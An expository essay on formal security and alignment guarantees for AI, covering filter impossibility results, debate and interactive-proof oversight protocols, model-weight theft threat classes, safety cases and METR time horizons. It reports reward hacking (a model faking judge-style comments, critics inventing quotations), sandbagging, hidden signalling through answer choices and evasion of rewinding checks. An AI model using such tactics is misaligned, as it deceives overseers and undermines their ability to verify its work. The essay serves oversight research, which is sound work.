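The other main result supports building a system from parts. One model proposes an answer and a second accepts or rejects it. For example, the first could be used for helpfulness and the second for preventing harm. The proof is a reduction from the whole system to its parts. If the parts are p₁-complete and p₂-complete, the whole is at least (p₁ + p₂ − 1)-complete, so parts with 0.99 and 0.98 give at least 0.97. The whole system's failure rate under attack is at most the sum of the parts' rates. If an attacker can make one part fail 2 percent of the time and the other 3 percent, the whole fails at most 5 percent of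 the time.

Villa and colleagues use this result to assess systems that control what AI agents may do. Progent lets an agent call only the tools that a task needs, but it doesn't check the text that the agent writes. Conseca has a language model write a security policy for each task, then enforces the policy mechanically. The model that writes the policy is open to the same kinds of attack as the model it protects, and Conseca checks each action separately, without considering the sequence. Villa and colleagues recommend that a separate checker review any proposed policy change.

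The framework makes such comparisons easier, but it doesn't yet show that any real system is secure. Its reduction relies on a checker that recognises harm, and nobody has one with a record comparable to that of AES, which the reduction for counter mode relies on. The theorems also take the ideal test φ as given. Developers can replace it with human judges or an automatic test, but their figures for p and the advantage will then measure how well the system satisfies the substitute.

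The framework doesn't count the model itself as an attacker, so harm that a model does on its own initiative shows up only as a lower value of p.

### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Villa and colleagues' checker may need about as much computing power as the model it checks. Developers would prefer a filter that uses much less computing power than the model and rejects harmful prompts before they reach it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such a filter can't protect some models.

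Take any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough. If time-lock puzzles exist, there is also a model and a source of harmful prompts, about as fast as the innocent one, such that

- the harmful prompts can make the model produce harmful output, and
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish them from the innocent prompts.

A *time-lock puzzle* is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve, even for someone with many computers. Cryptographers have candidate puzzles, whose security rests on the assumption that certain problems are hard to solve. Quantum computers would break the older candidates, but some recent ones rely on a lattice problem that may withstand them. In the auction, a faster algorithm might let someone read a sealed bid. Here the hardness assumption helps the attacker, so a faster algorithm would instead invalidate the proof that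 filtering is impossible.

Ball and colleagues prove similar results for other filters. In each case they show that some model exists for which the filter fails:

| What the filter does | Which filters fail | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects prompts | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Rejects prompts when the attacker shares a secret key with the model | All that run in polynomial time | One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
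| Rejects prompts when the model has a public key | All that run in polynomial time | Public-key encryption |
| Rejects answers | All that run in polynomial time, even if slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Rewrites prompts | Efficient ones that make only certain kinds of edit | Watermarks (hidden marks in text) that survive those edits |

The second and third results need weaker assumptions and defeat stronger filters, but they require a model that cooperates with the attacker.

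All five are statements about what can exist, and none shows that a model in use has this weakness. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way, but they reply that contrived weaknesses have mattered before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a flaw that people had considered a theoretical curiosity. The example is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but a developer can't use it to estimate how likely an ordinary model is to have such a flaw.

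The theorems also don't rule out filters that can inspect the model's internals, and the main theorem doesn't rule out prompt filters with about as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues see little point in a filter that powerful, because a developer who trusted it could use it in place of the model, and a developer who didn't would have to align it too. But a developer might trust a system to answer yes or no without trusting it to write programs or send emails, and might accept using twice as much computation.

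The result about answers applies only where harm is hard to recognise, since otherwise a filter is easy to build. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. In the formal version, neither the model nor the filter can consult the judge that decides what is harmful. Villa and colleagues correctly object that the model in this proof would fail their completeness test before anyone attacked it, but a filter is most useful when its owner doesn't trust the model.

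Later work is closer to real products. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) studies a combination that developers use, in which filters with limited computing power are paired with safety training that makes bad outputs less likely but never impossible. NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems* reports a proof, based on Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics, that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive prompt. NIST concludes that developers must keep looking for weaknesses and updating their guardrails. This is sensible advice, but the proof doesn't establish how much time or skill an attacker needs to find a prompt that succeeds.

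### Five classes of thief

Security specialists do use time and skill to describe people who might steal a model. The main target is the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, sorted such operations into five classes in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint the definitions:

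| Class | People | Time | Budget up to | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Their own hacking tools and systems |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access |
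| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

OC stands for "operational capacity". Each class bounds an attacker's capability by people, time, money, knowledge and access. RAND matched each class with a security level (SL), so SL3 should stop an OC3 operation.

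To decide what each level requires, though, RAND needed a list of methods. It interviewed 32 experts and collected 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and military takeover. The experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. RAND then required defences against a method from the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so only the top two levels need to stop them.

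The levels therefore resemble Common Criteria ratings more than a theorem. RAND describes its list as "not exhaustive" and expects capable states to have methods its experts don't know about. The experts also agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about less capable attackers, so the evidence is weakest for the most dangerous classes.

The scores also describe a single attempt. If each operation has a 5 percent chance of success, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeds. By RAND's definition, the top states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Budgets can mislead too, because a state can reuse a tool it has already developed at little extra cost.

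In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They kept the five classes because the attackers' resources hadn't changed, but they had to revise the list of methods because insights can leak through different channels. Weights are large files that a company can keep in a few places, whereas a researcher can give away an insight in a conversation or leave it visible on a screen. The list grew to 44 methods, six of them specific to insights. Some of the 44, such as using exposed passwords, are feasible even for OC1 because they depend on the defender's mistakes.

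Thiergart and colleagues base their draft standard on OC5. The standard concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so that AI companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. One is a physical limit on how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights, meant to prevent theft even if other defences fail. Like Hurwicz's prison island, it works whatever the thief plans, provided there is no other way out. At 10 kilobytes a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take more than three years, but a page of notes on an algorithmic insight would take less than a second.

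Companies can also set security requirements without naming an attacker. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. But Google may accept other security measures as adequate, for example if they match what other developers apply to similar models. Matching other developers only compares defenders with each other, and all of them might be too weak. A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, which would leave them exposed to OC4 and OC5 attackers.

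AI may also change what each class can do. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI available in April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than 2025's language models did, even to people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND study, AI assistance had made no statistically significant difference. An amateur with $1,000 still belongs to OC1, but may now manage attacks that experts in 2024 considered infeasible for that class. RAND's definitions can stay the same, but someone has to keep redoing the ratings that connect them to defences.

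Thiergart and colleagues also count a misaligned AI model as a kind of insider, one that might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the company. They expect defences against states to help with this threat, but the first version of their standard has no measures specifically for it.

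## What has it achieved when the AI itself may be dishonest?

The framework of Villa and colleagues protects a model from outsiders. Research on *scalable oversight*, the problem of checking AI systems that are more capable than their checkers, treats the model itself as the attacker. The model may use any strategy and has far more computing power than its checker, but it can act only by sending messages under rules the checker sets.

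### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) states the two properties such a proof needs. It is *complete* if an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim. It is *sound* if no cheating prover can convince the verifier of a false one, except with small probability.

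The sumcheck protocol is a standard example. Suppose a prover claims that

f(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y + 1

adds up to 15 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 1 + 3 + 2 + 7 = 13, and the verifier is willing to work out f only once.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y as a formula in x. The honest answer is 7x + 3, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13. The prover needs 15, so it sends 5x + 5.
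2. The verifier checks that 5 + 10 = 15, then picks x at random from 1 to 1,000, say 20. The prover's formula gives 105 there, but the truth is 143.
3. The verifier asks for f(20, y) as a formula in y. The honest answer is 61y + 41, but the prover now needs values that add up to 105, so it sends 5y + 50.
4. The verifier picks y at random, say 50, and works out that f(20, 50) = 3,091. The prover's formula gives 300, so the verifier rejects the claim.

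Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula has at most one chance in 1,000 of matching the true one at the random point. With 40 variables, each only to the first power, the total has about a trillion terms. The verifier still evaluates f only once, and it accepts a false claim with probability at most 40 in 1,000, or less if it picks from a wider range. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can't improve these odds, because it has to send each formula before it learns the next random number.

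This works because the verifier can put numbers like 20 and 50 into f. But many questions about an AI system's work depend on human judgment, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair, and nobody can ask a lawyer what the verdict would be if a yes-or-no fact equaled 20. Researchers therefore treat human judgment as an oracle, a box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that classical interactive proofs do not carry over to computations that consult such a box. They also cite a proof that no method with a single prover handles all of these computations. If a conclusion depends on a million human answers all being right, the verifier has to check every one.

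### Two debaters and a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei got around this obstacle in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) by adding a second prover. Two AI models defend opposite answers, and a human judges who wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which uses a library of ready-made code. Their disagreement narrows to which version of the library is installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the program.

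Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Their proof still works when the debaters appeal to an oracle, but it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described how debate can fail without that assumption. Later papers call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice splits its claim into parts, Bob picks a part to dispute, and they repeat this until a human can judge what is left. An honest Bob has to find the false part.

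Suppose x is the product of two very large prime numbers, and Alice claims that x is prime. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to find them. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false but can't tell which. If Bob guesses, the chance of being right is one in ten, and the chance of being right six rounds in a row is one in a million.

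Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so this trick, called an *obfuscated argument*, takes no special knowledge. Her lie is hard to expose because factoring is hard, which is also what protects encrypted messages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments, so debaters may well learn to use the trick in training.

The first repair was *doubly-efficient debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published in 2024. It limits both debaters to polynomial time and makes Alice write out the whole argument, down to steps that a human could judge. Bob can check each step as it comes, so Alice can't hide a flaw from him, and the judge looks only at the step that Bob disputes. But Alice can no longer go into detail only where Bob objects. In the programming example, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of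 the code works.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, reprint the version for judgments that vary from one occasion to the next. At each step, Alice estimates the probability of a yes. Alice and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers together decide whether the step counts as a yes or a no. If Bob disputes an estimate, the judge samples answers to that step and rules against Alice if the estimate is off by at least 1/(4d). Here d is 150K, and K measures how strongly small errors in single steps can affect the final answer. If K is 1, the judge tests for an error of 1 in 600 and needs

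192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 20 million

samples. This number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, which is what makes the theorem valuable. But no panel of people will answer 20 million questions to settle one dispute, so anyone who wanted to use the protocol would need much better constants.

### An opponent who only has to estimate

*Prover–estimator debate* (2025) brings back the splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Bob only estimates probabilities, and Alice has to show where they are wrong.

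1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the right answer is yes.
2. Alice states whether this estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into q subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely each combination of true and false subclaims is.
4. A trusted program draws a combination from Bob's estimates and works out what it implies for the original question. On average, Alice gains if Bob's new estimates disagree with the old one in the direction that Alice predicted.
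5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with that subclaim and Bob's estimate for it.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim, and Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if it predicted the direction correctly.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the factoring example, Bob can answer that x is certainly not prime and that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, with probability 0.1 for each range. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the first comparison. The range that Alice picks next probably contains no factor, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If Alice repeats this step, the error shrinks to 0.01.

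The soundness theorem covers every strategy that Alice can compute within its budget. For each one, some strategy for Bob limits Alice's average payoff to

s/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here s is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly, d is the number of levels of splitting, and ρ, explained below, measures how fragile an argument may be. The error η shrinks if Bob works harder. An honest Alice with suitable arguments gets a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, that payoff is at least 1/256. If Alice instead lies about half the questions and η is a tenth of 1/256, it gets at most 0.6/256. Training that rewards a higher payoff should therefore favour honesty.

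Like the definition of secure encryption, the theorem limits the channels Alice can use but not its strategy. Alice can run any computation within its resource limits, but it can influence the result only through its messages in the debate. The theorem models the judge as an oracle whose answer to a question never depends on what anyone said earlier, so it doesn't cover a debater that flatters the judge or wears the judge down.

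Bob's effort is comparable to Alice's, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it, only in the theoretical sense that it grows in proportion to the length of the question when q, d and η are fixed. Their bound on the size of Bob's program also grows with 2^(3q) and 1/η², and each operation may consult Alice's strategy. With nine subclaims, the first factor is 2²⁷, or about 134 million, and the η in the example multiplies that by another 6.6 million.

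The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find this Bob. The proof constructs Bob by repeatedly correcting its estimates against the truth, which nobody has in practice, and tailors it to one particular Alice. Developers have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained agents in prover–estimator games and found that the agents instead exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed no information.

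### Fragile arguments and an error in the proof

Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of 90 studies support it, and 60 do. This conclusion is wrong only if at least 15 of the 60 are wrong. If exactly 15 were wrong, chosen at random, each of the 60 would be wrong with probability 1/4, and the conclusion would certainly be wrong. The ratio of these two probabilities, ρ, is 4. An argument is *ρ-stable* if the chance of a wrong conclusion is never more than ρ times the largest chance of error in any one subclaim, however the errors are arranged. A proof in which all ten steps must hold is more fragile. One error at a random step makes each step wrong with probability 1/10 but always makes the conclusion wrong, so ρ is 10.

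The protocol needs arguments to be stable to be useful, but not to be safe. If Alice knows the right answer but can support it only with a fragile argument, Bob can win by being slightly too doubtful about many subclaims, and the judge rejects a true answer. A dishonest Alice can't exploit fragility, because the limit on its payoff holds whether or not its argument is stable. For mathematics, where arguments are usually fragile, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the proof instead.

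The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as authors. The old definition limited changes in *conditional* probabilities, such as the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, while the new one limits changes in each subclaim's probability taken alone. In the ten-step proof with one hidden error, the probability of each step taken alone falls only from 1 to 0.9. But if the first nine steps are right, the probability of the tenth falls from 1 to 0, so the old definition didn't count a single well-hidden error as a small change.

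### A simpler protocol that holds for every question

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then found a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob calculates how fragile the argument is, and Alice loses at once if the result is above an agreed threshold ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that one.

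Suppose Alice claims that 60 of the 90 studies are sound and support the drug, but her conclusion is false because at most 45 do. At least 15 of her 60 claims are then lies, so a random pick finds one with probability at least 1/4. If Alice has to split claims three times before a human can judge them, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/64. Repeating the debate 293 times raises this to 99 percent, whereas checking everything would mean judging 90³ = 729,000 claims. The rules don't allow Alice to claim only 46 supporting studies, because one lie would then be enough to support a false conclusion and Bob would have to check all 46 claims to be sure of finding it.

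They also block the factoring trick, because Alice's ten claims about ranges must all be true, which makes ρ equal to 10. An honest Alice can still defend a true claim that x is prime by using the Miller–Rabin test, which tests x with a number called a base. A prime passes with every base, while a composite number passes with at most a quarter of them. An argument that x passes with most bases has a ρ of about 2, because half the results would have to be wrong to overturn it.

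This guarantee holds for each question, not only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob doesn't have to know which subclaims are false or be trained against a particular Alice. Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box needs a number of human answers that grows like ρ to the power d, so no such protocol can do much better. To handle more fragile arguments, researchers would have to assume something about how people reach their judgments.

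### What a truthful debater can still pass on

These theorems are about whether the verdict is right. Holland and colleagues show that a debater can deliver the right verdict and still use the debate for something else. In their example, the debater Alice has to establish that a bridge is unsafe. It can do so with only true evidence, yet choose evidence that suggests maintenance was neglected, although nobody asked it to settle whether it was.

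A model can also hide a message in its choice among correct answers. Suppose someone asks it to find one faulty entry in a long list that has faulty entries in both halves. The model can name a faulty entry from the first half to signal 0 and one from the second half to signal 1. Every answer is correct, and 100 such answers carry 100 bits to anyone who knows the code.

Holland and colleagues measure this effect in doubly-efficient debate. Alice adds a small amount Δ to each probability estimate to signal one value of a hidden bit, or subtracts it to signal the other. If Δ is below 1/(16d), which is 1/2,400 when K is 1, Alice's chance of winning changes by at most about 1.3 percentage points. But the leaked information grows with Δ² times the number of steps, so the bit becomes readable after about 2,400² = 5.8 million steps, ignoring constants.

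Holland and colleagues' remedy lets Bob also challenge the average error over the last W steps, which exposes a steady bias of about 1/(d√W). If W is 10,000, the limit falls from 1/2,400 to 1/15,000, but the judge has to examine 10,000 steps instead of one. A debater that stays below the new limit needs about 225 million steps to reveal the bit, so the leak becomes about 39 times slower but does not stop. Holland and colleagues claim only that the remedy limits this one strategy, not that it keeps debates confidential.

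The SSH proof failed because its model left out something the attacker could observe. The definition of a break used here has a similar gap, since it covers only the verdict. Holland and colleagues suggest that designing incentives for agents of unknown ability might help.

### One prover that cannot remember

Debate makes no assumption about Alice's motives, but it assumes that Bob wants to object to her false claims. If the two models preferred to help each other, Bob could stop objecting. Chen and colleagues say it may be unrealistic to assume that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They designed single-prover proofs for *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the human answers is wrong. This lets the verifier check just a random sample of the answers.

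Guan and colleagues made this cheaper by using the fact that the verifier controls the computer on which the model runs. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and encodes a record of it, including every human answer it relied on, so that any two valid records differ in many places.
2. The verifier saves a copy of the prover's state.
3. The verifier asks for one entry of the record, restores the saved state, and asks for another.
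4. The verifier checks that the entries fit together and puts a sample of the questions to the real oracle.

The prover can't adapt its second answer to the first question, because it no longer remembers that question. It therefore does no better than if it had fixed the whole record in advance. Other proof systems achieve this with commitments, which usually need a hardness assumption. This protocol needs no such assumption and withstands a prover with unlimited computing power. One run accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3, and 20 runs reduce that bound to about one in 3.5 billion.

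Guan and colleagues tested it with a small image classifier as the oracle. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six of its pixels, and the computation takes a majority vote over many such guesses. The table compares the costs with those of running the whole vote directly:

| Guesses in the vote | Guesses the verifier checked | Verifier's time, relative to a direct count | Prover's time, relative to a direct count |
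|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 16.8 million | 78 | 0.39 | 59 |
| 67.1 million | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The number of guesses to check hardly grows, which matters most if each guess is an expensive human judgment. But the task was easy. Guan and colleagues concede that the verifier could have estimated the vote from a similar number of random guesses, without a prover. They also chose images with clear majorities and did not count the resources needed to save and restore the model.

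The most serious limit is that the protocol is no longer sound if the prover can leave itself notes in storage that the verifier doesn't restore. An AI agent with access to files or the web has many such places to write. The protocol replaces a limit on computing power with a limit on access, which the developer has to enforce.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge has to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of a suitable debate, where s is the number of gates in a circuit that computes the answer. For a million gates, this is about 23 bits.

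### What trained debaters do

The largest experiment so far comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

Without debate, the model learned to fool the judge. It inserted comments written to look like the judge's own, and was doing this almost every time by 60 percent of the way through training. Its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With debate, in which a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held up. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate and 72.6 percent without, compared with 77.3 percent for a model trained on the correct answers.

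The critic was less honest than it should be in theory. Kenton and colleagues told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded them for winning, and they learned to quibble. With no limit on length, the critic won almost every debate by writing long objections that impressed the judge. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they also leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrain them. They also discuss a similar experiment on easier problems, in which accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

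These results support debate as a training method, but they don't test the theorems closely, because the protocol had one critic, no recursive splitting, and a judge that was not an oracle. The choice of judge also seems to matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people benefited from debates in which each side had to defend an assigned statement and could not concede, while weaker AI judges did not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested untrained debaters on programming and puzzle tasks. Debate improved a weak judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and not at all in the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

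### From honest answers to a safe system

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues outlined one in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their argument needs four claims:

- The agent has become good at the debate game.
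- Being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest once it is in use.
- The setting can tolerate some errors.

The theorems about debate mainly support the second claim, and only for questions with stable arguments and judges whose answers are right. If people share a mistaken belief, an honest debater may lose to one that repeats the mistake. In their paper on prover–estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such systematic errors among the unsolved problems and acknowledge that the safety case has many more gaps.

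Kenton and colleagues' experiment bears on the first claim, but a model that wins debates by fooling the judge would also appear to play the game well. Buhl and colleagues address the third claim by proposing to keep training the agent while it is in use, because it could behave honestly in every training debate and differently afterwards.

The fourth claim limits where anyone could use such an agent. In the ideal equilibrium of prover–estimator debate, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, where ε is a small error that the designer chooses. If ε is 0.01, an agent that answers 1,000 questions may get nearly 50 wrong, and the theorem doesn't limit how much harm each wrong answer does. A company can accept this if it repeats important experiments before relying on them, but not if a single false result could cause a disaster.

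## Should alignment guarantees be stated against bounded capabilities?

A company that wants to use a powerful AI agent can argue for its safety in several ways. Joshua Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four kinds in *Safety Cases* (2024) by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond:

| Argument | Why the robber won't steal the diamond | The claim about an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | It could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions |
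| Control | The robber is in jail | It could not cause one under the developer's restrictions |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | It would not cause one even if it could |
| Deference | The head of the security service says the diamond is safe | A credible AI adviser judges it safe |

Inability and control arguments state a capability bound. They limit what the system can do and assume nothing about what it wants.

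### Why a bound is attractive

A capable learner finds moves that no designer listed. In Google DeepMind's debate experiment, the model trained without a critic learned to imitate the judge's comments. Tests for misconduct are also lists, and developers tend to add to them after an incident. Anthropic conceded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, that it had never tested one kind of security exercise before its models encountered it by accident. The exercise gave the model mixed signals about whether its surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted area. Anthropic has since added a test for this but expects that other gaps remain.

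A stated bound is also easier for critics to refute than a claim that a model is well behaved, because one demonstration that the model can do a task disproves the claim that it cannot. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They claimed that to cause severe harm, a model secretly pursuing its own aims would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

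*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of this argument by six people who worked about a day a week for three months. They soon found cases in which severe damage required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital placed more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases the damage came from access to a privileged channel and the failure of ordinary checks, so a limit on stealth may be the wrong limit to rely on. The reviewers could make this objection because the argument stated what it depended on, and they praise it for being more explicit than most.

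### A bound that comes from tests

In the encryption games, t and q are numbers that the designer chooses. A developer who makes an inability argument has to discover the model's limits by testing it. The argument usually forms part of a safety case, a format that, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965. Clymer and colleagues describe the steps:

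1. A *red team*, people who look for ways to break or misuse a system, lists strategies that the system or its users could follow to cause a catastrophe.
2. For each strategy, the team designs a safe *proxy task* that any system capable of the strategy should manage. To test whether a system could earn money and spread on the internet, for example, they might ask it to open an account on a website that pays for small online jobs.
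3. The developer trains the system on human demonstrations of the proxy tasks and finds that it still fails.
4. The developer argues that this training would have revealed a hidden ability and that the system won't acquire the ability while in use.

Step 1 again relies on a list. A reduction begins "for every algorithm A", but an inability argument covers only the strategies the red team thought of and the tasks that stand in for them. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will miss some strategies, so the developer must also show that the team is about as good at inventing them as the system and its users are. Step 3 guards against sandbagging, or failing on purpose, but it may not work if the system would do the task differently from the demonstrations, or if an advanced system can resist the training.

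Barrett and colleagues judged that DeepMind's results moderately supported the claim that Gemini did badly on those particular tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities needed to cause harm once deployed. The tests were narrow, nobody had ruled out sandbagging, and it was unclear whether the claim covered Gemini with the tools and memory it might have then.

Developers can allow for such doubts by keeping a *margin of safety*, a gap between what the system can do and what would be dangerous. The best-known measure for this is the *time horizon* used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The figure indicates how difficult the tasks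 are rather than how long the model takes, since models usually work several times faster than people.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the horizon doubles every d months, a margin of m lasts

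d × log₂ m

months. Suppose a dangerous task would take an expert eight times as long as the best model's horizon. Three doublings use up this margin, so it lasts 3 × 3.6 = 10.8 months, or about 11. The same margin looked safer under METR's earlier estimates for models released since 2023, which METR (2026) revised in January when it enlarged its set of tasks:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Life of an eightfold margin |
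|---|---|---|
| Original method | 165 days | 16 months |
| January 2026 | 131 days | 13 months |
| November 2026 | about 110 days | 11 months |

At the latest pace, a margin would have to be about a hundredfold to last two years. For a model with a horizon of 27 hours, the easiest dangerous task would then have to take an expert 2,700 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

The horizons are also uncertain. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time hardly changed, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. An apparent eightfold margin could then be 3.5-fold or 18-fold, and last from 6 to 15 months. Equal multiples of the horizon may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On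 the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

A more basic problem is that a 50 percent horizon is a poor measure of what a model can't do. METR's standard curve assumes that multiplying task length by a given amount always divides the odds of success by the same factor. If a model succeeds half the time on tasks at its horizon and 80 percent of the time on tasks a fifth as long, a fivefold increase in length cuts the odds from 4:1 to 1:1, a factor of 4. At eight times the horizon, the odds are still about 1:6, so the model would do the dangerous task about one time in seven. Its success rate would fall below one in a thousand only at about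 3,000 times the horizon. Trying again helps only on some tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also depends on the type of work. The writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own employees' work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the measured ones. Naam concludes that influential forecasts exaggerate what AI can do. That may be true of office research, but it offers little reassurance in a safety case, because breaking into a computer is more like METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can be scored by a program, than like most office work. A developer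 would have to measure the horizon on tasks that resemble the feared attack.

Cryptographers also depend on evidence from failed attempts, as the defeat of the 3SUM hypothesis showed, but they can easily restore a lost margin. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key, so moving from 128-bit to 256-bit keys would offset 128 doublings, or 38 years at METR's current doubling rate. An AI developer can't make the dangerous task longer, and is paid to make the model better.

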